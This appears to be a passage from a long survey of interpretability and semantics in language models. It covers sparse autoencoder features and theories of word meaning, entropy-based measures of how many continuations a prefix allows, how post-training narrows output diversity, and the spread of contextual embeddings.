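The fifth is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say the last one or two often are. In a larger test, the method had to pick out a word's real senses from a lineup of 20, most of which belonged to other words. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were right, compared with about 18% for random guessing. It did about as well as non-native English speakers.

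These directions represent alternative senses, though. A particular "tie" is a garment or a drawn match, and the sum averages over different uses of the word. In the feature composition view, *royal* and *masculine* are supposed to be true of the same king at the same time, so the results support the technique more than they support that view. An SAE applies the technique to a state in context, where ideally only one of the senses remains.

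### What a word's vector holds before context

A transformer also starts from static embeddings. If these were only labels for telling words apart, all the meaning at a token would have to come from the rest of the model. The philosopher François Recanati calls a similar view about people "meaning eliminativism". On this view, people store no fixed meaning for a word and work one out on each occasion, for instance from memories of past uses.

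Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, looked for stored meaning in RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019. They sorted its 50,265 static embeddings into 200 clusters and read through them. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly word fragments and symbols. They list 67 of the others as clear groupings by meaning, including body parts, time zones, words about smell, and a cluster containing "vampire", "monsters" and "dragons".

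It is easy to see a theme in a list of words, so they also used people's ratings of thousands of words. For each cluster, they checked whether its words' ratings differed from those of 100,000 random samples of the same size.

| Rating | Clusters that differed, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 36 |
| Pleasantness | 27 |
| Resemblance between the word's form and its meaning | 9 |
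| Taboo | 6 |

Two of the six taboo clusters contained only one rated word each, so they are weak evidence. A cluster may also track something that only correlates with a rating, and Grindrod and Grindrod suspect that short words partly explain the fourth row. Still, grouping words by grammar and spelling alone probably wouldn't produce the whole pattern. The embeddings seem to store meaning, at least in RoBERTa, which learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. A decoder-only model might store somewhat different information.

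In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2026) asks how this stored meaning interacts with context. Philosophers disagree about sentences such as "The leaves are green", said of a plant whose brown leaves someone has painted green. Semantic minimalists think that the sentence has a fixed literal meaning, even if the speaker communicates something else. Radical contextualists think that a word's stored meaning is never the right kind of thing to be what the word contributes on a particular occasion. Grindrod argues that transformers fall between these two views. The static embedding could be what the word contributes, because it is a vector of the same size as the later states, but attention almost always changes it.

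The argument from size is weak on its own. Two vectors can have the same number of entries and encode different things, and states in the highest layers mostly represent the next token. The neighbours of static embeddings are better evidence. In BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, the closest words to "horse" include "dog", "cattle" and "bike". The closest words to "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk".

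A single vector therefore has to cover both senses of "rock", as in Arora and colleagues' sums. The model treats "rock" the same way as "book", whose two senses (an object that can fall on someone's toe and a text that can be heartbreaking) are closely related. Grindrod finds this counterintuitive because people process the two kinds of ambiguity differently. Grindrod also leaves open whether context mainly adds information to the stored vector or removes it. SAEs could help answer this by showing which of the first layer's features for "rock" are still present in later layers, but researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer and would first have to match up the dictionaries.

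### Why language models seemed to support holism

Holism about meaning is the view that words mean what they do because of their relations to other words. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, argue that language models fit this view. They illustrate it with invented counts of how often some words occur near others:

| Nearby word | "dog" | "cat" | "bird" |
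|---|---|---|---|
| "paws" | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| "bark" | 77 | 4 | 10 |
| "wing" | 3 | 2 | 47 |

"Dog" and "cat" are similar here because both occur near "paws". The column for "dog" contains only its relations to other words. Neural networks learn more abstract dimensions, but they also place words with similar uses close together.

The best-known objection to holism is that it makes meaning unstable. If the meaning of every word depends on all the others, learning one new word changes every meaning, and two people with different vocabularies never mean the same thing. Grindrod and colleagues reply that only relative distances matter, just as rotating a map moves every city but keeps the distances between them the same. They trained two small models on growing amounts of text and found that a word's resistance to change was roughly proportional to how frequently and consistently people use it.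 A word can therefore have the same meaning in two models to the extent that it has the same neighbours in both.

This is a good reply to the objection, but it doesn't show that relations between words come first. "King" and "queen" would also be neighbours if each contained the feature *royal*. SAEs make this alternative more plausible by finding many features that people can interpret. This could still be a kind of holism if every word were related to every feature, but most features seem irrelevant to most words. For example, *man* is relevant to "bachelor" but not to "breakfast".

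An SAE rebuilds the state by adding features together, but a defender of feature composition can't conclude from this alone that the features must be parts of the meaning. Grindrod compares the features to strips of paper. If every English word were printed on its own sheet and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many of the strips would be interchangeable, and the right ones would rebuild any word, but they would not be parts of its meaning. The analogy doesn't account for the other evidence for features, since the strips have no interpretation of their own, and strengthening a feature inside a model can change what the model writes about.

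### The four features on "growing"

Grindrod's main objection comes from looking at real latents. For example, in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, only four latents are noticeably active at the word "growing" in the *Moby-Dick* sentence that begins "Whenever I find myself growing grim".

| Latent | Researchers' label | Activation, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 347 | "grow"/"grown" | 45.44 |
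| 3962 | words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" | 15.02 |
| 3139 | words ending in "-ing" | 12.43 |
| 3663 | physical or body-related verbs | 8.29 |

The percentages are probably relative to each latent's own maximum, so they don't show how much of the state each latent accounts for. Together, the latents describe reasonably well how "growing" is used in the sentence, but they don't break the idea of growth into parts such as *become* and *larger*, as a definition might. The first latent supplies the core meaning in one piece, and the others add grammar and context.

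Some of that context concerns what comes next. The label of latent 3962 describes a prediction. Grindrod notes that latent 3663 tends to respond to verbs that go with body parts, and connects this with the "mouth" that is growing grim. But "mouth" comes after "growing", so the model has not processed it yet, and the latent can at most reflect an expectation. If it does, a token's features and its likely continuations are not entirely separate accounts of its meaning.

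This is one word in a single-layer model. Grindrod chose it because so few latents were active. That should have favoured the composition view, but such a simple model may not be able to form abstract features. Grindrod also drew 25 latents at random from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, a larger model. Their labels include "references to salt in various contexts", air conditioning systems, and sports injuries and their consequences. Few of these latents look like basic parts of other meanings. But a random draw favours specific latents, because a general latent has only one entry in the dictionary no matter how often it is active. Drawing random tokens and listing their active latents would be a fairer test.

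### The residue when a part is removed

Fodor later turned against theories of this kind, partly because of what he called the residuum problem. If "red" means *coloured* plus something else, the remainder should also be a possible meaning. But whatever separates red from the other colours applies only to coloured things, so it seems to pick out red by itself, which makes *coloured* redundant. Likewise, the latent for "grow" leaves little for any other part of the meaning of "growing" to contribute.

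If features have strengths, it is also unclear what "king" would mean with *royal* at half its usual value. Grindrod does not endorse an answer to this problem or the earlier one. This one seems less serious, because a low value might mean that the feature is uncertain or not very relevant, rather than that the king is only half royal.

Work on hierarchies of features suggests an answer to the first. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier evidence that models represent "corgi" as the vector for "dog" plus a second vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Its SAE has general latents, each with its own small set of specific latents that can be active only when the general one is. The second vector for "corgi" is a residue in Fodor's sense. It has no meaning apart from "dog", but this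 isn't a problem because it never occurs alone. This shows that parts need not be complete meanings, though the SAE's design imposes the hierarchy, so the result doesn't prove that the model uses one.

### Whether features survive in larger dictionaries

The composition view has another problem if the parts of a word's meaning depend on the size of the dictionary. In larger SAEs, several specific latents often replace a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose a small SAE has latents for *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can instead use six latents, one for each combination of shape and color, so a blue square activates only one. This is sparser, but *blue square* is a worse candidate for a basic meaning than *blue*. In a related problem called absorption, a latent for women's names might stop responding to "Lily"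 because "Lily" has its own latent. Grindrod concludes that sparsity does not lead to basic meanings.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting is mostly temporary. They assume that every state is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list of $M$ atomic features. From this they prove a "recovery principle": an SAE too small to hold all the atoms will still find the most common ones, if it has the right number of active latents. If $p_i$ is how often atom $i$ is active, and the atoms are in order from most to least common, an SAE with $m$ latents will find every atom for which

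$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. It shrinks as the dictionary grows, so more atoms meet the condition. The guarantee is loose. If frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of $m$, which is about 362 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents. SAEs recovered far more than this kind of bound suggests when Peng and colleagues tried them on simulated data.

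Peng and colleagues tested three predictions that follow from the principle. They trained top-k SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors that two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, produced for 90 million texts. They counted two latents as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many latents in a small SAE reappear in every larger one | 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) of the latents in SAEs of 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes |
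| SAEs trained on different texts share latents | 26% to 59% matched between pairs of training sets |
| Large SAEs contain both general and specific latents | On average, SAEs of about 65,000 or 131,000 latents did best at every level of three hierarchies |

Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, gave a median match of only 1% for the second prediction. The first result is harder to judge, because a similarity of 0.7 is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions but still means an angle of about 45 degrees, so some matched latents could differ quite a lot. Around 30% of the latents had no match in at least one larger SAE.

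One of the hierarchies in the third test groups words by their first letters. The table shows how often the best latent for "words beginning with *a*" was active on words with four different beginnings.

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent split in the medium-sized SAE and reappeared in the largest one. Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three atoms, *pet*, *dog* and *cat*. An SAE with one latent for the family learns roughly *pet*. With two, it learns *pet and dog* and *pet and cat*, so no single latent responds to pets in general. With three, it can learn each atom separately.

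The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed 128 active latents, as many as the largest. The smallest had previously been allowed only 32. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. That would weaken Grindrod's objection, because a larger dictionary would not necessarily produce stranger parts.

The atomic theory does not remove the residue problem, however. Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity describes the states exactly, but only if the features occur in every possible combination. Nothing is *red* without being *coloured*. Let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be the directions for *coloured* and *red*, and $z_i$ and $z_j$ their strengths. Then for any $\lambda \ge 0$:

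$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

Both sides give the same state, but the right-hand side moves part of *red* to *coloured*. The same latents are active on the same texts either way. The data can therefore determine which features a word has, but not how much of "red" is the residue.

### From whole texts to single tokens

Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector, which people use for search and comparison. The SAE latents for these models include topics a passage can have, such as "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". In a generative model, the state at "bank" also has to carry grammatical information and help predict the next token. The recovery principle applies to any vectors that fit its assumption, including residual streams, but Peng and colleagues leave testing it on residual streams for future work. Their percentages are little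 evidence about tokens. Even the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 failed to capture much of what the model used.

Muchane and colleagues studied token states from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. In ordinary SAEs, absorption became more common as the dictionary grew, and their hierarchical design slowed the increase. But they kept the limit at 32 active latents for every dictionary size, and Peng and colleagues would expect splitting under those conditions. The increase could therefore come from the fixed limit rather than from a flaw in the atomic theory. Repeating the experiment with a higher limit would help decide between the two explanations.

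They also compared the eight strongest latents at the end of English sentences with those at the end of their translations. If these latents were parts of the meaning, most of them should have matched. English and French shared an average of only 3.1 of the eight in the ordinary SAE and 3.8 in the hierarchical one. Some difference is reasonable, because the last words may not correspond and the model has to continue in a different language. But the low overlap is a further sign that the strongest features at a token represent much besides the sentence's meaning.

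### Whether holism survives

Grindrod concludes that features can join the holist's network instead of replacing it. Words and features would both be nodes, with stronger connections between those closer in meaning. This fits the observation that related features tend to have similar directions. But directions are continuous, so there is always another direction between any two features, and the network might need infinitely many nodes.

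Grindrod replies that features are probably countable because not every direction has a meaning. For example, there is presumably nothing meaningful halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*. This is the weakest step in the argument because it relies on intuition, and the intuition is much less clear for shades of colour or for "tall", which Grindrod accepts may be continuous.

The atomic theory would give a better reason to think features are countable, since it assumes a finite list of them. But its features are building blocks, as the composition view requires, so countability would not favour holism. A stronger argument for holism is that features also need a source of meaning. Researchers label a latent by reading the passages that activate it and the words it makes more likely. If those relations to text also give the feature its meaning, then breaking "king" into *royal*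 and *masculine* only moves the holist's question from words to features.

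## Measuring how many continuations a word leaves open

Some prefixes have more plausible continuations than others. After "She walked to the", many continuations are plausible, while after "She walked to the bank to deposit a", few are besides cheques and money. Information theory has several measures of this continuation breadth. They measure the size of a completion cloud but not its content, so two prefixes can have the same breadth with no likely continuations in common.

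### Counting the options

Suppose a prefix has only four possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Counting them gives four, but this treats an unlikely token the same as a likely one. Shannon entropy takes the probabilities into account. A token with probability $p$ has a surprisal of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so the four tokens have surprisals of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The entropy is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its probability:

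$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i} = 0.5(1) + 0.25(2) + 0.125(3) + 0.125(3) = 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

If there were $k$ equally likely tokens, the entropy would be $\log_2 k$. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy therefore gives an effective number of options, called the perplexity of the distribution. Here it is $2^{1.75}$, or about 3.4. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a perplexity of $k$ as being as uncertain as one choosing among $k$ equally likely options.

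Researchers more often calculate the perplexity of a particular text. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) points out that this version uses only the probabilities of the tokens that occurred. If the text continues with the most likely of the four tokens, the perplexity at that position is 2, and if it continues with one of the least likely, it is 8. This version therefore measures how well the model predicted the text, while breadth depends on the whole distribution.

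The inverse Simpson index, which ecologists use to count species, is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. The sum is the probability that two independent draws give the same token, which is 0.34 here, so the index is about 2.9. It is lower than the perplexity because squaring gives rare tokens less weight. We can also count the tokens in the top-p set, the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. This set has three tokens if $p$ is 0.8 and all four if $p$ is 0.9. Many text generators sample only from the top-p set to avoid the thousands of very unlikely tokens.

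The last column of the table shows what happens if the two least likely tokens are synonyms and count as one option.

| Measure | Four options | Last two merged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 4 | 3 |
| Entropy | 1.75 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Perplexity | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Inverse Simpson index | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Top-p set, $p$ = 0.9 | 4 | 3 |

The plain count is useless for a real model, because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability. In the training text, though, only a few tokens follow a given context. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that if a model is large enough and trains for long enough, its final states for two contexts end up pointing in the same direction whenever the same set of tokens follows both, even if the tokens' frequencies differ. A small transformer showed the predicted pattern, but its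 training text had only 104 different tokens and about 400 different contexts. In ordinary text, most long contexts occur only once, so each is followed by a single token.

### Different words for the same meaning

Merging the synonyms lowered the entropy from 1.75 to 1.5 bits, although the model's predictions had not changed. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, developed a measure called semantic entropy to deal with this problem. They have a model answer the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy over the groups:

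$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s$ is an answer and $c$ is a group of answers. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The ordinary entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.94, equivalent to 2.6 equally likely answers. Grouping the first two answers lowers the entropy to 0.33, equivalent to 1.4 equally likely answers.

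Two answers go in the same group if a smaller model, trained to recognise entailment, classifies each as entailing the other. The model's input includes the question with each answer, because "Paris" alone doesn't entail anything about France. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that the model was correct about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several grouping methods with human judgements and found weaker agreement, from 0.60 to 0.89 on scales where 1 is a perfect match.

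Grouping also requires a yes-or-no decision about answers that are merely similar. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes an alternative, kernel language entropy, which uses degrees of similarity. It puts the similarities in a matrix and calculates the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. In the four-token example, each entry can be the similarity of two tokens times $\sqrt{p_i p_j}$. If the last two tokens have a similarity of 0.5, the entropy is 1.70 bits, between 1.75 for unrelated tokens and 1.5 for exact synonyms.

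Semantic entropy works best for questions with short answers. Two stories that begin "She walked to the bank" will almost never entail each other, so nearly every sample would form its own group, and the result would mostly reflect the number of samples. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found no agreed unit of variation to count instead. One researcher had seen a model write stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether to call them similar. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) chooses the units in advance. A second language model labels each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, and the measure is the average entropy of the labels.

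### Breadth and informativeness

A word can leave few likely continuations and still hardly change the model's prediction. This happens with "time" after "Once upon a", because almost no other word could have stood there. To measure what a word adds, one can compare the continuations after it with the average over all the words that could have taken its place, each weighted by its probability. This average is the model's prediction for what follows that position when the word there is unknown. If the meaning of "bank" is the change it makes, the average is also a reasonable baseline for measuring that change.

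If $W$ is the word, $C$ is the continuation, and all probabilities depend on the text before the word, the average is $P(c) = \sum_w P(w)P(c \mid w)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a word moves the distribution away from it:

$$D(w) = \sum_c P(c \mid w)\log_2\frac{P(c \mid w)}{P(c)}$$

Suppose two words are equally likely and only two continuations are possible. One word makes the first continuation certain, and the other leaves both continuations equally likely.

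| | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the narrow word | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 |
| After the broad word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.208 |
| Average over the words | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.811 | |

The mean of the two divergences is 0.311 bits. This is the mutual information between the word and the continuation, which follows from multiplying each divergence by $P(w)$ and adding them up:

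$$\sum_w P(w)\,D(w) = \sum_{w,c} P(w,c)\log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)} = I(W;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid W)$$

The last expression is the entropy before the model sees the word minus the average entropy after it, or 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311. The mutual information describes the position in the sentence, because it averages over every word that could appear there. The divergence $D(w)$ is the better measure of what "bank" contributes because it is calculated for one word in that position.

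The narrow word is more informative in this example only because the two words are equally likely. If the narrow word has a probability of 0.9, the average becomes (0.95, 0.05). The narrow word's distribution then diverges from the average by 0.07 bits, and the broad word's by 1.20 bits. The broad word is unexpected, and it raises the probability of the second continuation from 0.05 to 0.5.

Subtracting entropies for each word separately would give different scores. In the original example, the narrow word lowers the entropy by 0.811 bits, while the broad one raises it by 0.189. The mean is again 0.311, but the broad word now has a negative score, as if it had removed information. Readers do learn something from a word that opens up new possibilities, which is a reason to prefer the divergence.

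### Grammar, missing knowledge and temperature

The entropy of the next token depends heavily on grammar. "She walked to the" must be followed by a noun or an adjective, and English has thousands of each. After "bank", the next token is probably a full stop or a common word such as "and" or "to". The entropy will usually be lower after "bank" than after "the", even though the story may be able to continue in almost as many ways. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) makes the general point that uncertainty about tokens mixes uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording and syntax. Comparing "bank" with other words that fit the same slot removes some of the effect of grammar.

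Tokens can also be fragments of words. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) reports what Pythia, a family of small open models, predicts after "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The top five tokens from one version included "h" and "was", which probably begin "hive" and "wasp". The entropy at that point therefore depends partly on how the tokenizer divides words.

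Jacobs and Grobol mainly compared the models with people. For each of 3,085 unfinished sentences, at least 100 people had typed the next word. When three-quarters of the people gave the same word, Pythia gave that word a probability of only about 0.25 on average. The models spread probability across possible next words more evenly than people spread their answers, so the models' predictions overstate how open the sentences are to human readers. Larger versions of Pythia matched people better, but the largest one tested has only 2.8 billion parameters, and much bigger models could behave differently.

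A model's distribution may also be broad because the model lacks knowledge. "The capital of Burkina Faso is" has one correct continuation, but a weak model might divide its probability among several cities. Any good model should still have a broad distribution after "My favourite city is". *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) divides total uncertainty into the entropy within a single model and the uncertainty about which model is right. The arithmetic is the same as for words. If the two rows of predictions in the last table came from two equally plausible models, 0.5 bits of the total would be uncertainty within the models and 0.311 bits would be disagreement between them.

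The semantic entropy of one model measures only the uncertainty within that model, and disagreement between models is hard to estimate when they have billions of parameters. But Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy was better than the other measures they tried at predicting whether a model would answer correctly, so missing knowledge often does show up as breadth within one model.

Sampling at temperature $T$ replaces each probability $p_i$ with one proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$, which changes breadth without changing what the model has learned. At a temperature of 0.5, the four probabilities from the first example become 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05, and the perplexity falls from 3.4 to 2.3. Restricting the distribution to its top-p set can also reduce the perplexity. Any figure for breadth should therefore be reported with the temperature and the cutoff.

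### From the next token to whole continuations

A completion cloud consists of whole texts. In principle, one can calculate its entropy by following every possible continuation and adding up the next-token entropies along the way. If $y$ runs over all the unfinished texts that begin with the prefix $x$, including $x$ itself, then

$$H(\text{continuations of } x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, H(p_y)$$

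where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model reaches $y$, and $p_y$ is its next-token distribution there. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, call the average of this quantity over a set of prompts canopy entropy. Its exponential is the effective number of complete texts, which is usually enormous. They estimated a canopy entropy of 55.7 for the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on maths problems, using natural logarithms. This corresponds to about $10^{24}$ equally likely answers.

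A long text has more places to branch than a short one, so it helps to have a measure per token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor. For continuations of $N$ tokens with total entropy $H$ in natural logarithms, it is

$$B = e^{H/N}$$

If the same number of options were open at every step, $B$ would be that number. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this average doesn't show where the branching happens. A model that chooses between two tokens and then between two more has four equally likely texts and a branching factor of 2. So does a model that chooses among four tokens and then has only one way to continue. A word therefore counts as equally broad by this measure whether the whole choice comes at the next token or part of it comes later.

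Both teams estimate these measures by sampling. Yang and colleagues used 50 outputs per prompt. Small samples tend to miss rare branches, which makes the estimates too low. The estimates also depend on the tokenizer, so comparisons between two versions of the same model are more reliable than comparisons between unrelated models.

Bradley and Vigneaux measure size differently in their theory of texts as a space of distances. The magnitude of a space is a general mathematical notion of size, and for an ordinary finite set it is simply the number of elements. They calculate it for all the texts that begin with $x$, using a scale parameter $t$ that multiplies all the distances:

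$$\text{Mag}_x(t) = \#T(x) + (t-1)\sum_y H_t(p_y), \qquad H_t(p) = \frac{1 - \sum_i p_i^t}{t-1}$$

$\#T(x)$ is the number of possible completed texts, and $H_t$ is the Tsallis entropy. At $t=2$, the Tsallis entropy is one minus the sum of squared probabilities used in the inverse Simpson index, or 0.66 for the first example. As $t$ approaches 1, it becomes the Shannon entropy in natural logarithms. If adding any one of the four tokens brings the text to its maximum length, the magnitude at $t=2$ is 4.66. It would be 4 if one token were certain and 4.75 if all four were equally likely.

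For $t$ above 1, the magnitude increases when the model becomes less certain after any prefix, as measured by $H_t$. At $t=1$, the magnitude is the number of completed texts, and its rate of change with respect to $t$ is the sum of the Shannon entropies $H(p_y)$. The total entropy of the continuations is the same sum with each term multiplied by $\pi(y \mid x)$.

This missing factor makes magnitude a poor measure of a completion cloud. Nearly all possible continuations of "She walked to the bank" are nonsense, but magnitude counts the model's uncertainty after each one as much as its uncertainty after a sensible one. Bradley and Vigneaux note that ordinary entropy of the completed texts gives more weight to likely texts, and they leave related measures of diversity for later work.

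### How post-training narrows the distribution

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which often starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The next stage might be direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks such as multiple-choice questions, news writing and stories. They used a temperature of 1 and a top-p cutoff of 0.9. Post-training typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. Post-training had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

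Sampling settings therefore matter less after post-training. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removing the top-p cutoff reduced the base Llama-3-70B's accuracy on science and maths questions from 78.0% to 63.5%. The post-trained version's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

The branching factor also tended to fall as an output got longer in both kinds of model, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find the cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued, which suggests that models generally become more predictable as they follow their own text. A fair comparison between two words therefore requires them to be at similar positions.

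Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which even the base model has few likely continuations. In one experiment, the base Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, but a small post-trained model supplied a word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. The branching factor dropped quickly. This fits their explanation, but the small model supplied words where the most options were open, and choosing any word there might narrow the rest of the answer, whatever the word's style. Inserting words sampled from the base model at the same points would help separate the two effects.

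The total number of continuations doesn't always shrink when the branching factor does, because post-trained models often write longer answers. Cheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task, choosing each token from the 100 most likely at a temperature of 1. The table gives their results before and after post-training.

| Task and model | Branching factor | Canopy entropy |
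|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 1.23 → 1.16 | 55.7 → 40.5 |
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.31 → 1.51 | 458 → 108 |
| Maths, Gemma-3-12B | 4.98 → 1.15 | 487 → 56.7 |
| Stories, Qwen3-8B | 4.03 → 2.11 | 445 → 454 |
| Stories, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.24 → 3.07 | 1,320 → 471 |
| Stories, Gemma-3-12B | 8.68 → 2.16 | 692 → 892 |

Gemma's stories branched much less at each token after post-training, but their total entropy rose by 29%. Qwen's total entropy rose slightly, within the margin of error. Base models sometimes responded to a request for a story by completing it as a short piece of text, so part of the difference between base and post-trained models comes from their doing different tasks.

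These figures count tokens, but the range of meanings can change differently. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 through its training stages on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and used the same kind of eigenvalue entropy as above to calculate the effective number of different answers from how similar their meanings were. This number fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 after post-training. In creative writing, a score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning version of the model, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

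*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also found that post-trained models varied the attributes of their stories much less than base models, and that larger post-trained models were mostly less varied than smaller ones. Cheng and colleagues found that entropy per token was a better guide to variety of meaning in post-trained models than in base models. The same increase in entropy went with nearly three times as large an increase in variety after post-training, on the scale of their statistical model. But post-trained models typically had a lower baseline of variety for the same entropy and length.

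The narrowing depends on how developers train the model. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost 62% of its variety of meaning during supervised fine-tuning on answers from only two other models. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of that variety on average but were much less accurate on maths problems.

Some of the lost breadth was incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained on an instruction-following test, about 60% on maths problems, and less than 10% on one of the programming tests.

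## Measuring a word's breadth across the contexts where it occurs

Entropy and the branching factor measure what can follow one prefix. Usage breadth is instead a property of a word type, such as "bank" in general, and is undefined for a single occurrence. To measure it, researchers run a model on a large corpus, record the internal state at every occurrence of the word, and calculate how spread out these states are.

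### The spread of a cloud of states

Each state is a vector, also called a contextual embedding, so a word's occurrences form a cloud of points. A tight cloud means the model represents the word in much the same way wherever it occurs. The usual measure of spread rescales every vector to length 1 and takes the length of their mean, $\ell$. This length is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction, 0.71 for two vectors at right angles, and 0 for two opposite vectors, which cancel out.

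Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *A New Formulation of Zipf's Meaning-Frequency Law through Contextual Diversity*, convert this length into a breadth $v$:

$$\ell = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \Big\rVert, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{\ell\,(d-\ell^2)}{1-\ell^2}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the rescaled vectors, $d$ is their number of dimensions, and $\kappa$ measures how tightly they cluster around their mean. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, an $\ell$ of 0.9 gives a $v$ of 0.0002, and an $\ell$ of 0.7 gives 0.0007. The formula assumes a single round cluster. The vectors for a word with two distinct senses may form two clusters, which can give the same $v$ as one wide cluster.

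The quantity $\ell^2$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of occurrences, including each occurrence paired with itself, and $1-\ell^2$ is the variance of the rescaled vectors. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, use the same arithmetic without rescaling, so the mean squared length of the vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus their variance. In the sixth layer of a small BERT model, "once" and "winked" have similar mean squared lengths, 494.1 and 485.6. For "once", the squared length of the mean is 239.9 and the variance is 254.2. For "winked", they are 404.5 and 81.1, so the uses of "winked" are much more alike.

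"Once" is a function word with little content of its own. Ethayarajh (2019) found in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that words such as "the", "of" and "to" have some of the most varied vectors, although they have few distinct senses. A word's breadth of use therefore seems to depend more on the variety of its contexts than on its number of meanings.

### How uneven geometry distorts the spread

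Ethayarajh also found that the vectors of unrelated words point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. In GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

A vector shared by all states makes a word's occurrences look more alike than they are. Suppose that any two occurrences of a word have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and that unrelated words have a similarity of 0. Adding the same vector to every state, at right angles to all of them and three times as long, raises these similarities to 0.95 and 0.90. The word's uses are as varied as before, but $v$ is about 14 times smaller.

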